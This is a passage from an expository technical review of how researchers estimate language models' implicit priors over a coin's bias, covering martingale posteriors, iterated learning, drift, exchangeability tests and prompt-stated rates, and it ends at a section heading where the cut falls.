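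The shares are draws from the prior even though nobody has drawn a θ. By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable model's runs have the same distribution as if someone had drawn θ from the prior and then flipped a coin with that bias, and in such runs the share of heads approaches θ. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) states more generally that generating a long sequence from an exchangeable model is equivalent to sampling the hidden parameter.

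Under a uniform prior, the first flip is heads with probability 1/2. If it lands heads, the next is heads with probability 2/3, and after two heads the probability is 3/4. Each result makes the same result more likely on later flips, but each new flip counts for less than the one before, so the probability of heads settles at a different value in each run. Over many runs, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

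Statisticians call the distribution of these levels a martingale posterior. The name comes from the martingale property, which holds when a model's forecast for a later flip, averaged over its own predictions of the flips in between, equals its forecast for the next flip. This property is weaker than exchangeability, but Falck and colleagues explain that it ensures that the forecasts in each run converge, by a theorem of Joseph Doob, and that the average of the limits equals the first forecast. If the prompt already contains some flips, the same procedure gives draws from the posterior.

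*TabMGP* (2025) notes that runs can settle even without the martingale property. The shares then still have a well-defined distribution, but it may not be the model's prior. For example, if a model gives heads a probability of 0.70 on the first flip and 0.50 on every later one, the share of heads settles at 0.50 in every run. Reading the histogram as the prior would imply that the model is certain the coin is fair, which contradicts its first prediction. So it is worth comparing the average share with the first-flip probability before reading a prior from the histogram.

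#### How long the runs should be

In a short run the share of heads also varies by luck. For runs of m flips,

Var(share) = Var(θ) + P(HT)/m

where P(HT), the probability of heads followed by tails, equals the average of θ(1 − θ). Under Beta(70, 30), θ has a variance of 0.0021, but the shares in 20-flip runs have a variance of 0.0125. Treating those shares as draws from the prior would give a strength of about 16 instead of 100. Subtracting the last term of the formula corrects the variance, though not the shape of the histogram.

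The researcher could also record the model's forecast at the end of each run instead of the share. For a coherent model with a Beta prior, the variance of these forecasts is m/(s + m) times the variance of the prior, or one sixth of it for Beta(70, 30) and 20 flips. The prior's variance lies between the variance of the forecasts and the variance of the shares.

Longer runs shrink both errors but give the model more chances to depart from Bayesian prediction. Falck and colleagues observe that if a model does so with a small probability at each step, the chance of at least one departure grows quickly with the length of the run. At 1% per flip, that chance is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. In their coin experiments, they gave models 50 observed flips and found that the forecasts mostly stayed steady over 25 generated flips but drifted more often over 100. They therefore used short runs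 to measure spread and applied the same procedure to a Bayesian reference model so that both would have the same excess variance.

They measured how the spread narrowed as the prompt included more flips of a fair coin. For Mistral 7B and the 170-billion-parameter GPT-3, it narrowed at close to the Bayesian rate. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, it narrowed more slowly, and GPT-3.5's spread was also too small after few flips. These are the spreads of posteriors after at least some data, so they don't give the prior directly, but they show that the method can produce usable numbers from real language models.

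Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the method to ordinary questions by having the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one prompt. Its average probabilities for the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues compare this drift to the warm-up period of a sampling algorithm. It raises some concern about using the method to recover the prior, because the belief the model settles on differs from the one it started with.

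To reduce the early drift, Kim and colleagues put a few "seed" answers in the prompt, each sampled independently from the model in a separate conversation. With five seeds, the drift was much smaller. But seeds would narrow the measured prior even for a perfectly coherent model, because they lack the tendency to agree that flips in one run get from sharing a single unknown θ. Under Beta(3.5, 1.5), five independent seeds reduce the standard deviation of the long-run shares from 0.187 to 0.169. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that seeding ignores the correlations between answers, which this method is supposed to measure.

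*AutoElicit* (2024) applies the method beyond coins. It finds a model's prior for a statistical analysis by having the model generate whole datasets and fitting the parameters to each one.

### Iterated learning

The third method asks the model for an estimate of the bias instead of a flip. It comes from psychology, where researchers first used it to study how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. With a coin, it works as a loop:

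1. Tell the model how many heads came up in ten flips.
2. Ask it to estimate the coin's bias.
3. Have a computer simulate ten flips of a coin with that bias.
4. Start a new prompt with the new result, and repeat.

After enough steps, the estimates should be draws from the model's prior, provided that each answer is a random draw from the posterior given the ten flips. To see why, suppose that the current estimate already is a draw from the prior. The ten simulated flips then have the distribution that someone with this prior would expect. Averaged over data with that distribution, posteriors give back the prior:

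Σ p(θ | data) p(data) = p(θ)

So the next estimate is again a draw from the prior. The loop leaves this distribution unchanged, and a chain that starts from a different one approaches it. This procedure is Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing data given θ and drawing θ given the data.

A chain approaches a stronger prior faster. With ten flips per step and a prior of strength s, each step multiplies the expected distance between the estimate and the prior mean by 10/(10 + s). After twelve steps, less than 1% of the initial distance remains for s = 5, but 89% remains for s = 0.1. A chain therefore needs hundreds of steps to approach a very weak prior.

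The method is useful because it can amplify a prior that hardly affects any single answer. The main worry is that it requires answers to be posterior draws, while people and models asked for an estimate may give their best guess, which is the same every time. Setting the temperature to 1 doesn't solve this, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on "70" will still nearly always answer 70.

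#### The results for GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to language models. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task at temperature 1. In the version published in 2025, they identify the model as an April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo. The findings are therefore now mostly of historical interest, but later work on the method starts from them.

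For coins, the chains started from biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At each step, GPT-4 was given the result of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100 flips of the same coin. The distribution of predicted proportions of heads gradually became U-shaped, with most of its mass near 0 and 1. Interpreted as GPT-4's prior, this distribution makes a coin of unknown bias almost certain to be heavily weighted toward heads or tails.

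Their table of convergence times lists one step for coins, but the distribution kept spreading after that. They tested convergence for the causal chains with a Mann-Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher or lower than another. If they used it for coins too, it could easily have missed a distribution that widened around the same centre.

A second set of chains concerned causal strengths. GPT-4 read about DNA fragments, 16 of them exposed to a protein and 16 not, and estimated how often a gene would turn on with and without the protein. One parameter, w₀, is the strength of the background causes and the other, w₁, is the strength of the protein. If the protein promotes the gene, the model of the task is that either cause can turn it on independently:

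P(gene on, with protein) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

If the protein prevents expression, the probability is w₀(1 − w₁). These chains converged after seven or eight steps. The recovered priors looked much like those of human participants, who tend to expect the candidate cause to be strong and have no clear expectation about the background. Zhu and Griffiths had only the published plots of the human data, so they compared the two sets of priors by eye.

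They also checked whether the recovered prior could predict new judgments. They asked GPT-4 about samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments and compared its answers with those of Bayesian models with three different priors. The "sparse and strong" prior in the table favours explanations with few but powerful causes. RMSD, the root-mean-square deviation, measures the typical size of the error.

| Prior | RMSD, promoting | RMSD, preventing | Correlation, promoting | Correlation, preventing |
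|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the chains | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior, but the evidence is fairly thin. The recovered prior predicted answers slightly better than a uniform one for promoting causes, but for preventing causes it had a higher correlation and a slightly larger error. The test is also in tension with the method, because it predicts each answer with the mean of the posterior, whereas the chains recover the prior only if the answers are random draws from the posterior.

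The third set covered six everyday quantities, including men's lifespans, the length of poems, film takings and the reigns of pharaohs. For lifespans, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. The computer then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan. The most common values matched those from human chains for all six quantities, though GPT-4's priors were often narrower. The distributions for pharaohs differed because people overestimate how long they reigned, while GPT-4 gave more accurate figures.

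These chains also assume that the participant has the same rule for generating data in mind as the experimenter. If the rules differ, iterated learning can give a biased prior, according to *PriorProbe* (2026). This may happen in the lifespan task. The chain recovers the right prior only if the model treats the man's age as a random point in his life, so that a low age is evidence of a short life. But a model asked about "a random 51-year-old man" may instead consider how long men of 51 tend to live.

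Suppose that half of all men died at 40 and half at 80, and that the model had learned this distribution. If it based its answers on survivors, its chain would weight each lifespan by its length and so give 80 two-thirds of the time. The recovered prior would then overstate how long men live, even though every answer was sensible.

### Drift without a prior

The U-shape for coins may have a simpler explanation. The model might just repeat the proportion it sees, answering 70 out of 100 after seven heads in ten. Its estimates would then change only through chance in the simulated flips. Chance can take the estimate to 0 or 1, where it stays, because a coin with either bias always lands the same way.

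In this drift, an estimate of θ is followed by one with mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/10. The quantity θ(1 − θ) is largest for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands the same way, and its expected value is multiplied by 0.9 at every step. Starting at θ = 0.5, it falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.07 after twelve steps. By then about six chains in ten have reached 0 or 1, so the histogram is U-shaped even though no prior has influenced it.

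Reali and Griffiths (2009) analysed this problem for human learners in *The evolution of frequency distributions*. If learners draw from their posteriors, the chain converges to the prior. If each learner instead gives a fixed estimate based on the posterior, the chain converges to something other than the prior. The process is then the same as a standard model of genetic drift with mutation, in which a gene's frequency changes by chance between generations and the prior acts as mutation. For example, with ten flips per step and a uniform prior, a learner that always answers with its posterior mean produces estimates with a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of the prior's 0.29.

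Reali and Griffiths also ran chains with people. In one experiment, participants learned two made-up names for the same object, and each participant's choices became the training data for the next. Early participants used the names about as often as they had heard them, but by the fourth generation everyone used only one name per object. The best-fitting prior was Beta(0.026, 0.026), an extreme U-shape. Simple copying would have preserved about two-thirds of the initial variation over four generations, so drift alone is too slow to explain this.

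They then repeated the experiment with coins. The experimenter secretly swapped in two-headed and two-tailed quarters so that the first participants saw nine flips of one kind and one of the other. Each participant predicted ten more flips, and the next participant in the chain saw flips in those proportions. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved back towards an even split. The best-fitting prior was Beta(4.38, 4.38), which has a single peak at 0.5. In the remaining chain, the first participant predicted ten tails, and everyone after that also predicted extreme proportions.

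People have a U-shaped prior for names and a bell-shaped one for coins. Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's coin chains with the human chains for names, and with how often English text uses phrases for different probabilities. The appropriate comparison is with the human coin experiment, which gave the opposite result to GPT-4's.

### Separating drift from a prior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, raised the drift explanation for language models and proposed controlling for it by starting the chains from different numbers of heads and comparing where they end. If a model copies, the average estimate never changes, so a chain that starts with three heads in ten has a 30% chance of ending at 1 and a 70% chance of ending at 0, whereas if it draws from its posterior, the final distribution is the same wherever the chain starts. Zhu and Griffiths used three starting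 points, so splitting their final histogram by starting point would be a simple version of this test.

Cui and Yu used the same coin prompt on six models, not including the one Zhu and Griffiths had tested. The share of GPT-4o-mini's chains that ended at 1 followed the starting proportion, as copying predicts. The chains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled into a bell shape around 0.5 from every start, much like the human coin chains. Llama-3.1-70B's chains settled at low values. GPT-4o's chains all ended near 1, because the model avoided predicting zero heads and so its chains could leave 0 but not 1. Gemma-2-2B tended to avoid predicting all heads.

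For lifespans, by contrast, all six models gave similar distributions from every starting point. A model choosing the lifespan that best fits the man's age would predict that he dies at once, but none of the six did. The drift objection therefore applies less to the everyday quantities than to the coins.

The control can mislead in both directions. GPT-4o passed because its chains ended in the same place from every start, but Cui and Yu do not believe that GPT-4o expects every coin to land heads. A model that always answers with its posterior mean would also pass, and its recovered prior would be too narrow. A model that drew from its posterior under a very weak prior would seem to fail, since 89% of the initial difference between chains remains after twelve steps when the prior's strength is 0.1.

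A more direct control is to ask the same question many times. After seven heads in ten flips, a model with a uniform prior has the posterior Beta(8, 4). If it samples its answers from this posterior, about two-thirds of them should lie between 0.54 and 0.80. The answers should scatter just as widely under a strongly U-shaped prior. A model that copies the observed frequency will output 0.70 every time, and one that outputs its posterior mean under the uniform prior will always give 0.67. This test needs no chain, so slow convergence can't distort the result.

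Answers that don't scatter may still reveal the prior. Under a Beta prior of strength s, the posterior mean after ten flips rises by 1/(s + 10) with each extra head. If a model answers 0.25 after two heads and 0.67 after seven, the slope is 1/12 and the strength is 2. Copying the observed frequency of heads gives a slope of 1/10, which corresponds to a strength of zero, so estimates alone can't distinguish copying from the posterior mean under an extremely weak U-shaped prior.

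The two-flip method can help distinguish a U-shaped prior from drift. Under a U-shaped prior such as Beta(0.05, 0.05), a single head raises the probability of a second to 1.05/1.10, or about 0.95. If GPT-4 had such a prior, the flips it generated should have come in long runs of the same result, but Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that they alternated too much. Their prompts asked for flips of an ordinary coin, while the iterated-learning prompt asks the model to evaluate a coin's bias, which suggests that the coin may be unfair. Both results could be right if GPT-4's predictions fit different priors under the two prompts. Drift seems the more likely explanation for the U-shape, and measuring the probability of a second head under the iterated-learning prompt would help to settle it.

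## Testing whether the predictions fit any prior at all

The formulas for a prior's mean and strength return numbers for almost any predictions, including predictions that no prior could produce. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.70 on the first flip, 0.85 after one head and 0.45 after one tail. The first two predictions imply a Beta prior of strength 1, while the first and third imply a strength of 1.8. Neither strength means much if the predictions contradict each other, so it helps to check them for consistency before fitting a prior. The simplest check needs only these three predictions.

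### Two flips

Before any flips, a coherent model must give the second flip the same probability of heads as the first. The probability for the second flip is an average over the two possible results of the first:

P(H) = P(H) × P(H after H) + P(T) × P(H after T)

The right side is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.73, so the check fails by 0.03. This equation is the martingale property for two flips. Subtracting P(HH) from both sides gives P(HT) = P(TH), the condition that the earlier check on heads after a tail is based on. In the example, the model's P(HT) is 0.105 and its P(TH) is 0.135.

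An error of 0.03 matters more when the prior is strong. The first two readings imply a variance of 0.105, so the error makes the prior's strength uncertain but leaves little doubt that it is weak. A strong prior such as Beta(70, 30) has a variance of only 0.0021, and the same error would be about fourteen times as large.

As with the variance, the researcher should run the check on each phrasing separately, because averaging can make a model fail when every phrasing passes. Suppose that under one phrasing a model's predictions fit a uniform prior, with a probability of heads of 0.50 on the first flip, 0.67 after a head and 0.33 after a tail. Under another phrasing, it gives heads 0.90 whatever came before. Both sets of predictions pass the check, but their averages are 0.70, 0.78 and 0.62. These averages give 0.73 on the right side of the equation and 0.70 on the left, so they fail by 0.03.

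A model can also pass this test when no prior fits its predictions. Suppose a model starts at 0.50 and then always assigns a probability of 0.60 to the next outcome differing from the last. It passes because 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.50, but its implied variance is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, and no prior can have a negative variance.

### Reordering longer sequences

For longer sequences, exchangeability comes down to two requirements. The next prediction must depend only on the counts of heads and tails so far, and the next two flips must be interchangeable after any sequence. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* applies a theorem of this kind, by Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini, to language models (the 2025 paper uses it to make their predictions more nearly Bayesian). If f(n, k) is the probability of heads after k heads in n flips, the second requirement is

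f(n, k) × [1 − f(n + 1, k + 1)] = [1 − f(n, k)] × f(n + 1, k)

This repeats the two-flip check starting from each possible pair of head and tail counts. If the order of flips doesn't matter, 231 predictions cover every pair up to 20 total flips.

Testing whether order matters takes more prompts, because 20 flips with 10 heads have 184,756 possible orderings. The smallest such test uses two flips. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) defines an "exchangeability error" as the total variation distance between a model's predictions before and after swapping two observations. The alternating model above has an error of 0.20, since it predicts heads with probability 0.60 after heads-tails and 0.40 after tails-heads.

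For longer prompts, a researcher can test a random sample of the orderings. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), the experimenters drew 50 random orderings of the earlier trials for each prediction and measured how much the probability of the response varied. One task was to pick the odd one out of three objects, where the order of trials carries no information. In the other, each trial depends on the previous response. Models fine-tuned on human behaviour showed almost no variation on the odd-one-out task. The second task is needed because a model that ignored order on every task would also show little variation on the first.

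Coin-flip tests need a similar control, because a model that ignores the flips passes every reordering test. Some chat models in Li and colleagues' experiments nearly ignored them. The researcher should therefore also change the number of heads and check that the prediction changes. The way a model fails a reordering test can show how it uses the flips. For example, if moving the heads to the end of the list raises the predicted probability of another head, the model gives recent flips more weight, which a discount factor can describe.

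### Martingale tests on generated flips

The tests that take the most computation have the model continue a sequence by itself. Falck and colleagues ran the best-known ones in 2024, on six models that are now old: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompt described independent tosses of a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing 1, then listed the observed results. In the main experiment, the models saw 50 results from a coin with θ = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and generated 25 or 100 more.

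Each setting used 200 continuations, so settings with longer continuations required 20,000 generated flips. GPT-4 needed a separate request for every flip, because its chat interface would otherwise have marked which flips the model had written, and a difference between given and generated flips would spoil the test.

Falck and colleagues calculated two statistics from the continuations. T₁ is the share of ones in the first half minus the share in the second half, which detects drift. T₂ compares how often two ones occur next to each other with how often they occur a set distance apart, which detects patterns such as alternation. Both should be zero on average for any model with the martingale property. The table shows both statistics for four simple predictors, using 100 flips generated from an empty prompt and a distance of ten flips for T₂.

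| Predictor | Two-flip error | Swap error after two flips | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 0.70 on the first flip, 0.50 afterwards | 0.20 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Starts at 0.50, gives a change 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Starts at 0.50, rises by 0.001 per flip | 0.001 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.005 |

For comparison, Falck and colleagues simulated the same number of continuations from a Bayesian model with a Beta(1, 1) prior. They repeated this 300 times and took the range that held 95% of the results. The choice of prior hardly matters after 50 flips. In one setting, replacing Beta(1, 1) with Beta(1, 11) moved the limits of this range by only about 0.0001.

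Most models passed with 25 generated flips, though GPT-4 failed at θ = 0.3 and 0.5, and failures were more common with 100. The greater precision of the longer test may partly explain this. For a fair coin, sampling error alone gives T₁ a range of about ±0.028 with 25 flips and ±0.014 with 100, so a difference of 0.02 between the halves would pass the short test and fail the long one. But precision can't be the whole explanation, because when Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2 and Mistral 100 flips and had them generate 1,000 more, the share of ones kept rising.

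The models did worse on numbers drawn from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. In the main experiment, with a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5 did not, but its numbers had a variance of 0.71, which is too low for any prior over the mean. Uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread of the numbers themselves, so a Bayesian's predictions must have a variance of at least 1. In a third experiment, which used made-up medical records instead of numbers, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

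Falck and colleagues argue that unusual priors don't explain the models' predictions. They point to GPT-3.5, whose spread was too small after a few flips but then narrowed too slowly, so that it was too large after many. A strong prior near the true bias could explain the small initial spread, but it would also keep the spread small after many flips.

They concluded that in-context learning in large language models is not Bayesian and warned against using models to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) extends the warning to simulated survey respondents, because social scientists usually treat survey answers as exchangeable.

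### Small errors that add up

Falck and colleagues anticipated one reply to this conclusion, that small errors accumulate over a long continuation. The two-flip check fails by some amount at each point in a sequence, and the expected change in the forecast over a continuation is the sum of the average failures. If the failures average +0.001 per flip, the forecast is expected to rise by 0.01 over ten flips and by 0.10 over a hundred.

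So a model can fail badly over 100 flips even when a prior describes its first few predictions well. But a steady rise in the share of ones still requires errors that favor ones, because errors in random directions would mostly cancel.

Drift doesn't always grow with length. In the repeated-question experiments of Kim and colleagues, which also covered OLMo-3-7B, most of it came in the first few answers. They compared the models' probabilities at different steps, not just the sampled answers. This removes some of the sampling noise and would make the coin test more precise too. But a forecast that has stopped drifting may be worse than the original one. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama's repeated answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once.

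Training can reduce these errors. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the models so that their early predictions matched their later ones, and the drift fell sharply. Falck and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences from coins with uniformly distributed biases. The model then followed the martingale property more closely, though it still failed some checks.

The same idea applies to beliefs that change during reasoning. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's initial belief predicts which way the model will revise it. A Bayesian's initial belief can't predict this, because only new evidence should move the belief.

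### A wider set of hypotheses

Another reply is that a model may be Bayesian without assuming that the flips are independent. Suppose it gives equal prior weight to a fair coin and to a process in which each result differs from the last with probability 0.9. After heads, tails, heads, tails, the alternating process is much more likely, and the probability of heads next is 0.84. After heads, heads, tails, tails, the fair coin is more likely, and the probability is 0.53. Both predictions follow from Bayes' rule, but they differ even though the counts are the same, so the model fails the reordering test. It fails because the order of the flips is evidence about which hypothesis is true.

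A weaker symmetry can be used to test one version of this idea. Aswadi and colleagues explain that predictions are Markov exchangeable if the probability of a sequence depends only on its first outcome and on how often each pair of consecutive outcomes occurs. For example, HHTH and HTHH both start with heads and contain one HH, one HT and one TH, so they must have equal probability. HHHT contains different pairs, so its probability may differ. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that, if every outcome keeps recurring, such predictions are equivalent to a prior over Markov chains, processes in which each outcome depends only on the one before. A researcher could therefore restrict the reordering test to sequences with the same first outcome and the same number of each pair.

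This would explain a habit of alternating better than it would explain the drift. A Markov chain normally settles into a steady share of heads fairly quickly. If the share keeps rising over 1,000 flips, the model would probably need hypotheses in which the coin's bias changes.

The reply is also empty if any hypothesis is allowed. Any set of next-flip predictions defines a probability for every sequence, and a prior that puts all its weight on that one distribution reproduces the predictions perfectly. The claim that a model is Bayesian over some wider set therefore has content only when someone specifies the set.

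Falck and colleagues tested the narrow claim that the model treats flips as independent given θ. Their results count against a single prior over θ, which is what someone measuring a model's beliefs about a coin wants to find. The results don't refute the theory of Xie and colleagues, which, as Falck and colleagues note, uses hidden Markov models and so doesn't strictly assume this independence.

### Averaging over orderings

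*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply. Transformers usually receive positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the prompt, so their predictions can change when the same data is reordered. Chlon and colleagues argue that when order carries no information, a model should be judged by its average performance across orderings.

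The first version of the paper had serious problems. Torrielli (2025), in *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)*, objected that its central equation mixed two incompatible measures of information. Torrielli also pointed out that its experiments measured the absolute change in the log probability of the next flip when the prompt became one flip longer, which is not the martingale property.

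That number is above zero even for a perfect Bayesian, who changes the forecast after every flip. With a uniform prior and sequences with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the number should average about 0.11 at length 10 and 0.02 at length 50. A revised version of the paper reports 0.74 and 0.26 for an OpenAI model. The excess suggests that the model reacted too strongly to single flips or to their order, but this measure can't tell which.

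In their later rewrite, Chlon and colleagues concede that transformers are not in general exactly exchangeable, and ask how much this costs in log loss. Let b be the correct Bayesian prediction, q the model's prediction for one ordering, and q̄ the average of q over orderings. Then

average of KL(b‖q) = KL(b‖q̄) + order penalty

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the penalty is never negative. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.70, and the model gives 0.60 for one ordering and 0.80 for another. The averaged prediction is exactly right, and the order penalty is 0.036 bits per flip. That is a small loss for a predictor, but a swing of 0.20 is large for someone trying to measure a prior, because the effect of one extra flip may be only 0.05.

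They compared the averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B with those from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. The divergence was 0.011 bits after 4 flips and 0.002 bits after 256, equivalent to errors of about 0.06 and 0.03 for probabilities near one half. After 4 flips, the model's predictions were also 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency of each outcome. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just copying the frequency, though the frequency is a weak baseline because it is zero for any outcome that hasn't occurred yet. The comparison hardly distinguishes Beta(0.5, 0.5) from Beta(1, 1), so it is little help in identifying which prior fits.

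Averaging over orderings can also make a poor predictor look coherent. One example is a predictor that is certain the next flip will match the last one. If k of the n flips are heads, a random ordering ends in heads with probability k/n, so the averaged prediction is k/n. A Bayesian with a prior of almost zero strength would predict the same, but this predictor ignores every flip except the last. The order penalty reveals the problem, because the predictor's certainty makes the log loss infinite. An averaged result is therefore hard to interpret without the spread across orderings.

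That spread is considerable in actual models. Reordering the same 20 flips gave the OpenAI model's predictions a standard deviation of 0.10, which fell to about 0.05 with 200 flips. For Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation was about 0.07 with 16 examples in the prompt. When Chlon and colleagues reset the position numbers at the start of each example, the variance fell by a factor of 21, so most of the effect depends on the model's information about position.

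They also trained small transformers on simulated coin flips. The order of the flips had no effect on predictions without positional encodings and very little with them, where the standard deviation across orderings was at most about 0.001. Chlon and colleagues attribute failures of exchangeability to the encodings, but this comparison suggests that encodings only make order effects possible. The large effects in Qwen more likely come from pretraining on text, where order nearly always matters. However, the small networks differ from Qwen in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

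Averaging over orderings is still useful. Averaging over 25 random orderings reduces a standard deviation of 0.10 in single predictions to 0.02. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* also found that permuting the examples brought predictions closer to Bayesian ones. But a prior fitted to such averages describes the model together with the averaging, so a single prompt may produce a rather different prediction.

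*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the more modest claim that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that is only roughly Bayesian, and that the places where the Bayesian model fails are informative. That seems right for coins. A fitted prior can be a good summary of how a model responds to a few flips, as long as the errors in the coherence checks are small compared with the effects it summarises. None of the later studies repeated the 2024 coin test on a current frontier model, so the size of those errors today is unknown.

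### Belief states inside pretrained models

All of these tests use a model's outputs. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the activations of six pretrained models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they designed for the study. For each process, one can calculate a belief state, the Bayesian posterior over its hidden states given the letters so far. They trained linear probes, which predict a quantity as a weighted sum of activations, to recover this belief state.

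The best layer's probe explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the belief states, depending on the model and process, while probes trained on shuffled or random belief states explained almost none. Balcells and colleagues also edited the part of the activations that the probes had found. Predictions stayed about as good when the researchers put in the correct belief state and became much worse when they put in an unrelated one, so the models seem to use this information. However, the researchers had picked processes that the models predicted well, so the results may not extend to harder ones.

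This is the strongest evidence so far that a model trained on ordinary text can represent a Bayesian posterior, but the posterior is over the hidden state of a process rather than a coin's bias. Balcells and colleagues distinguish between working out which process generated the letters and tracking that process's hidden state. Their main probes used only positions after the first 15,000 letters, when the models' predictions had stopped improving and the first task was largely over. Such a probe would have nothing to detect for a coin of fixed bias, which is a hidden Markov model with a single state. Its belief state never changes, and the only uncertainty is about which process it is.

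The study does support the reply about wider hypotheses. Qwen3.5-9B predicted the sequences better than any rule that uses only the latest letter, so it must have learned longer patterns from the prompt. A model that can do this may well assign some probability to patterns in a list of coin flips, even when the prompt describes the flips as independent.

Closer evidence about coins comes from Chlon and colleagues, whose probes recovered the number of ones and the sequence length almost perfectly from activations in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, copying a small part of the activations from one prompt into another moved the second prompt's prediction most of the way to the first's. A Bayesian needs only these counts from the flips, but a program could store them without representing a distribution over θ. A better test would compare prompts with 7 heads in 10 flips and 70 heads in 100,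 which have the same share of heads but should leave different amounts of uncertainty about θ. An internal feature would be a good candidate for the spread of the posterior if changing it altered how far the next flip moved the prediction without altering the current prediction.

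## Telling the model the parameter

The most direct way to shift a model's prior over a coin's bias is to state the bias in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues put sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time" before an unfinished report of a flip and measured the probability of heads. Someone who believed the sentence would give heads a probability of 0.20, whatever their prior had been. Someone who only partly believed it would end up in between:

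P(heads) = t × X + (1 − t) × m

Here X is the stated rate, m is the prior mean without the statement, and t is the trust placed in the statement, from 0 to 1. With m = 0.70 and t = 0.5, the prediction is 0.45 when the stated rate is 20% and 0.75 when it is 80%. The prediction rises by 0.30 as the stated rate rises by 0.60, so the slope is 0.5, which equals t. A researcher can therefore estimate a model's t by varying X and fitting a line to the predictions.

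### Results for coins

Stating the rate hardly changed the base models' probability of heads, which stayed at roughly 60% to 80%. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%, but they were still biased towards heads.

Gupta and colleagues plot the total variation distance (TVD) between the prediction and the stated rate, not the prediction itself, which makes the plots easy to misread. A model that always gives heads a probability of 0.70 has a TVD of 0.50 when the stated rate is 20% and 0 when it is 70%. The perfect score at 70% comes from the model's original bias toward heads and is not evidence of updating. The table compares this model with three other simple ones.

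| Model | TVD at 0% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives heads 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Half trusts the statement | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Fully trusts the statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always gives the likelier outcome, heads at 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.36 |

The TVD of the first two models forms a V when plotted against the stated rate, with its lowest point at 70%. The steepness of the arms is 1 minus the slope of the predictions against the stated rate, so a flatter V means the model uses the stated rate more. Averaging over phrasings blunts the bottom of the V. If a model ignores the rate and gives heads 0.60 under half of the phrasings and 0.80 under the other half, its average TVD at 70% is 0.10, even though its average prediction is the correct 0.70.

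The last row may explain part of the tuned models' improvement. A model that always names the likelier outcome is perfect at 0% and 100% and poor in the middle. A line fitted to its predictions at rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, has a slope above 1 because the model exaggerates how far the rates in between are from 50%. The predictions are therefore worth plotting as well as fitting with a line.

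It can be reasonable for a base model to give little weight to the stated rate, since it has no instruction to take the prompt as true. A writer who mentions a coin that rarely lands heads may well be about to report that it landed heads. But this would hardly justify giving heads the same probability whatever rate the prompt states.

### Results for dice

In the dice version, the prompt stated how often dice land on a particular face. Gupta and colleagues averaged over all six faces and 50 phrasings, for 300 trials at each rate. This time the base models generally did better than the tuned ones. The base models came closest to the stated distribution at rates of about 50% to 60% and did worse at higher rates. Some tuned models hardly changed with the rate, while others improved as it rose.

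The best rate for the base models suggests that they responded to the statement. A model that ignores it gives the named face a probability of 1/6, averaged over the six faces. If the correct distribution splits the remaining probability equally among the other five faces, such a model's average TVD can't be lower at 55% than at 17%.

However, the models may have responded only to which face the prompt named. A model that ignores the percentage and gives any named face a probability of 0.55 would also do best when the stated rate is 55%. The coin experiment can't separate these effects, because its statement names heads, which the models already favour. Stating the rate of tails in half of the prompts would help.

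### Three different failures

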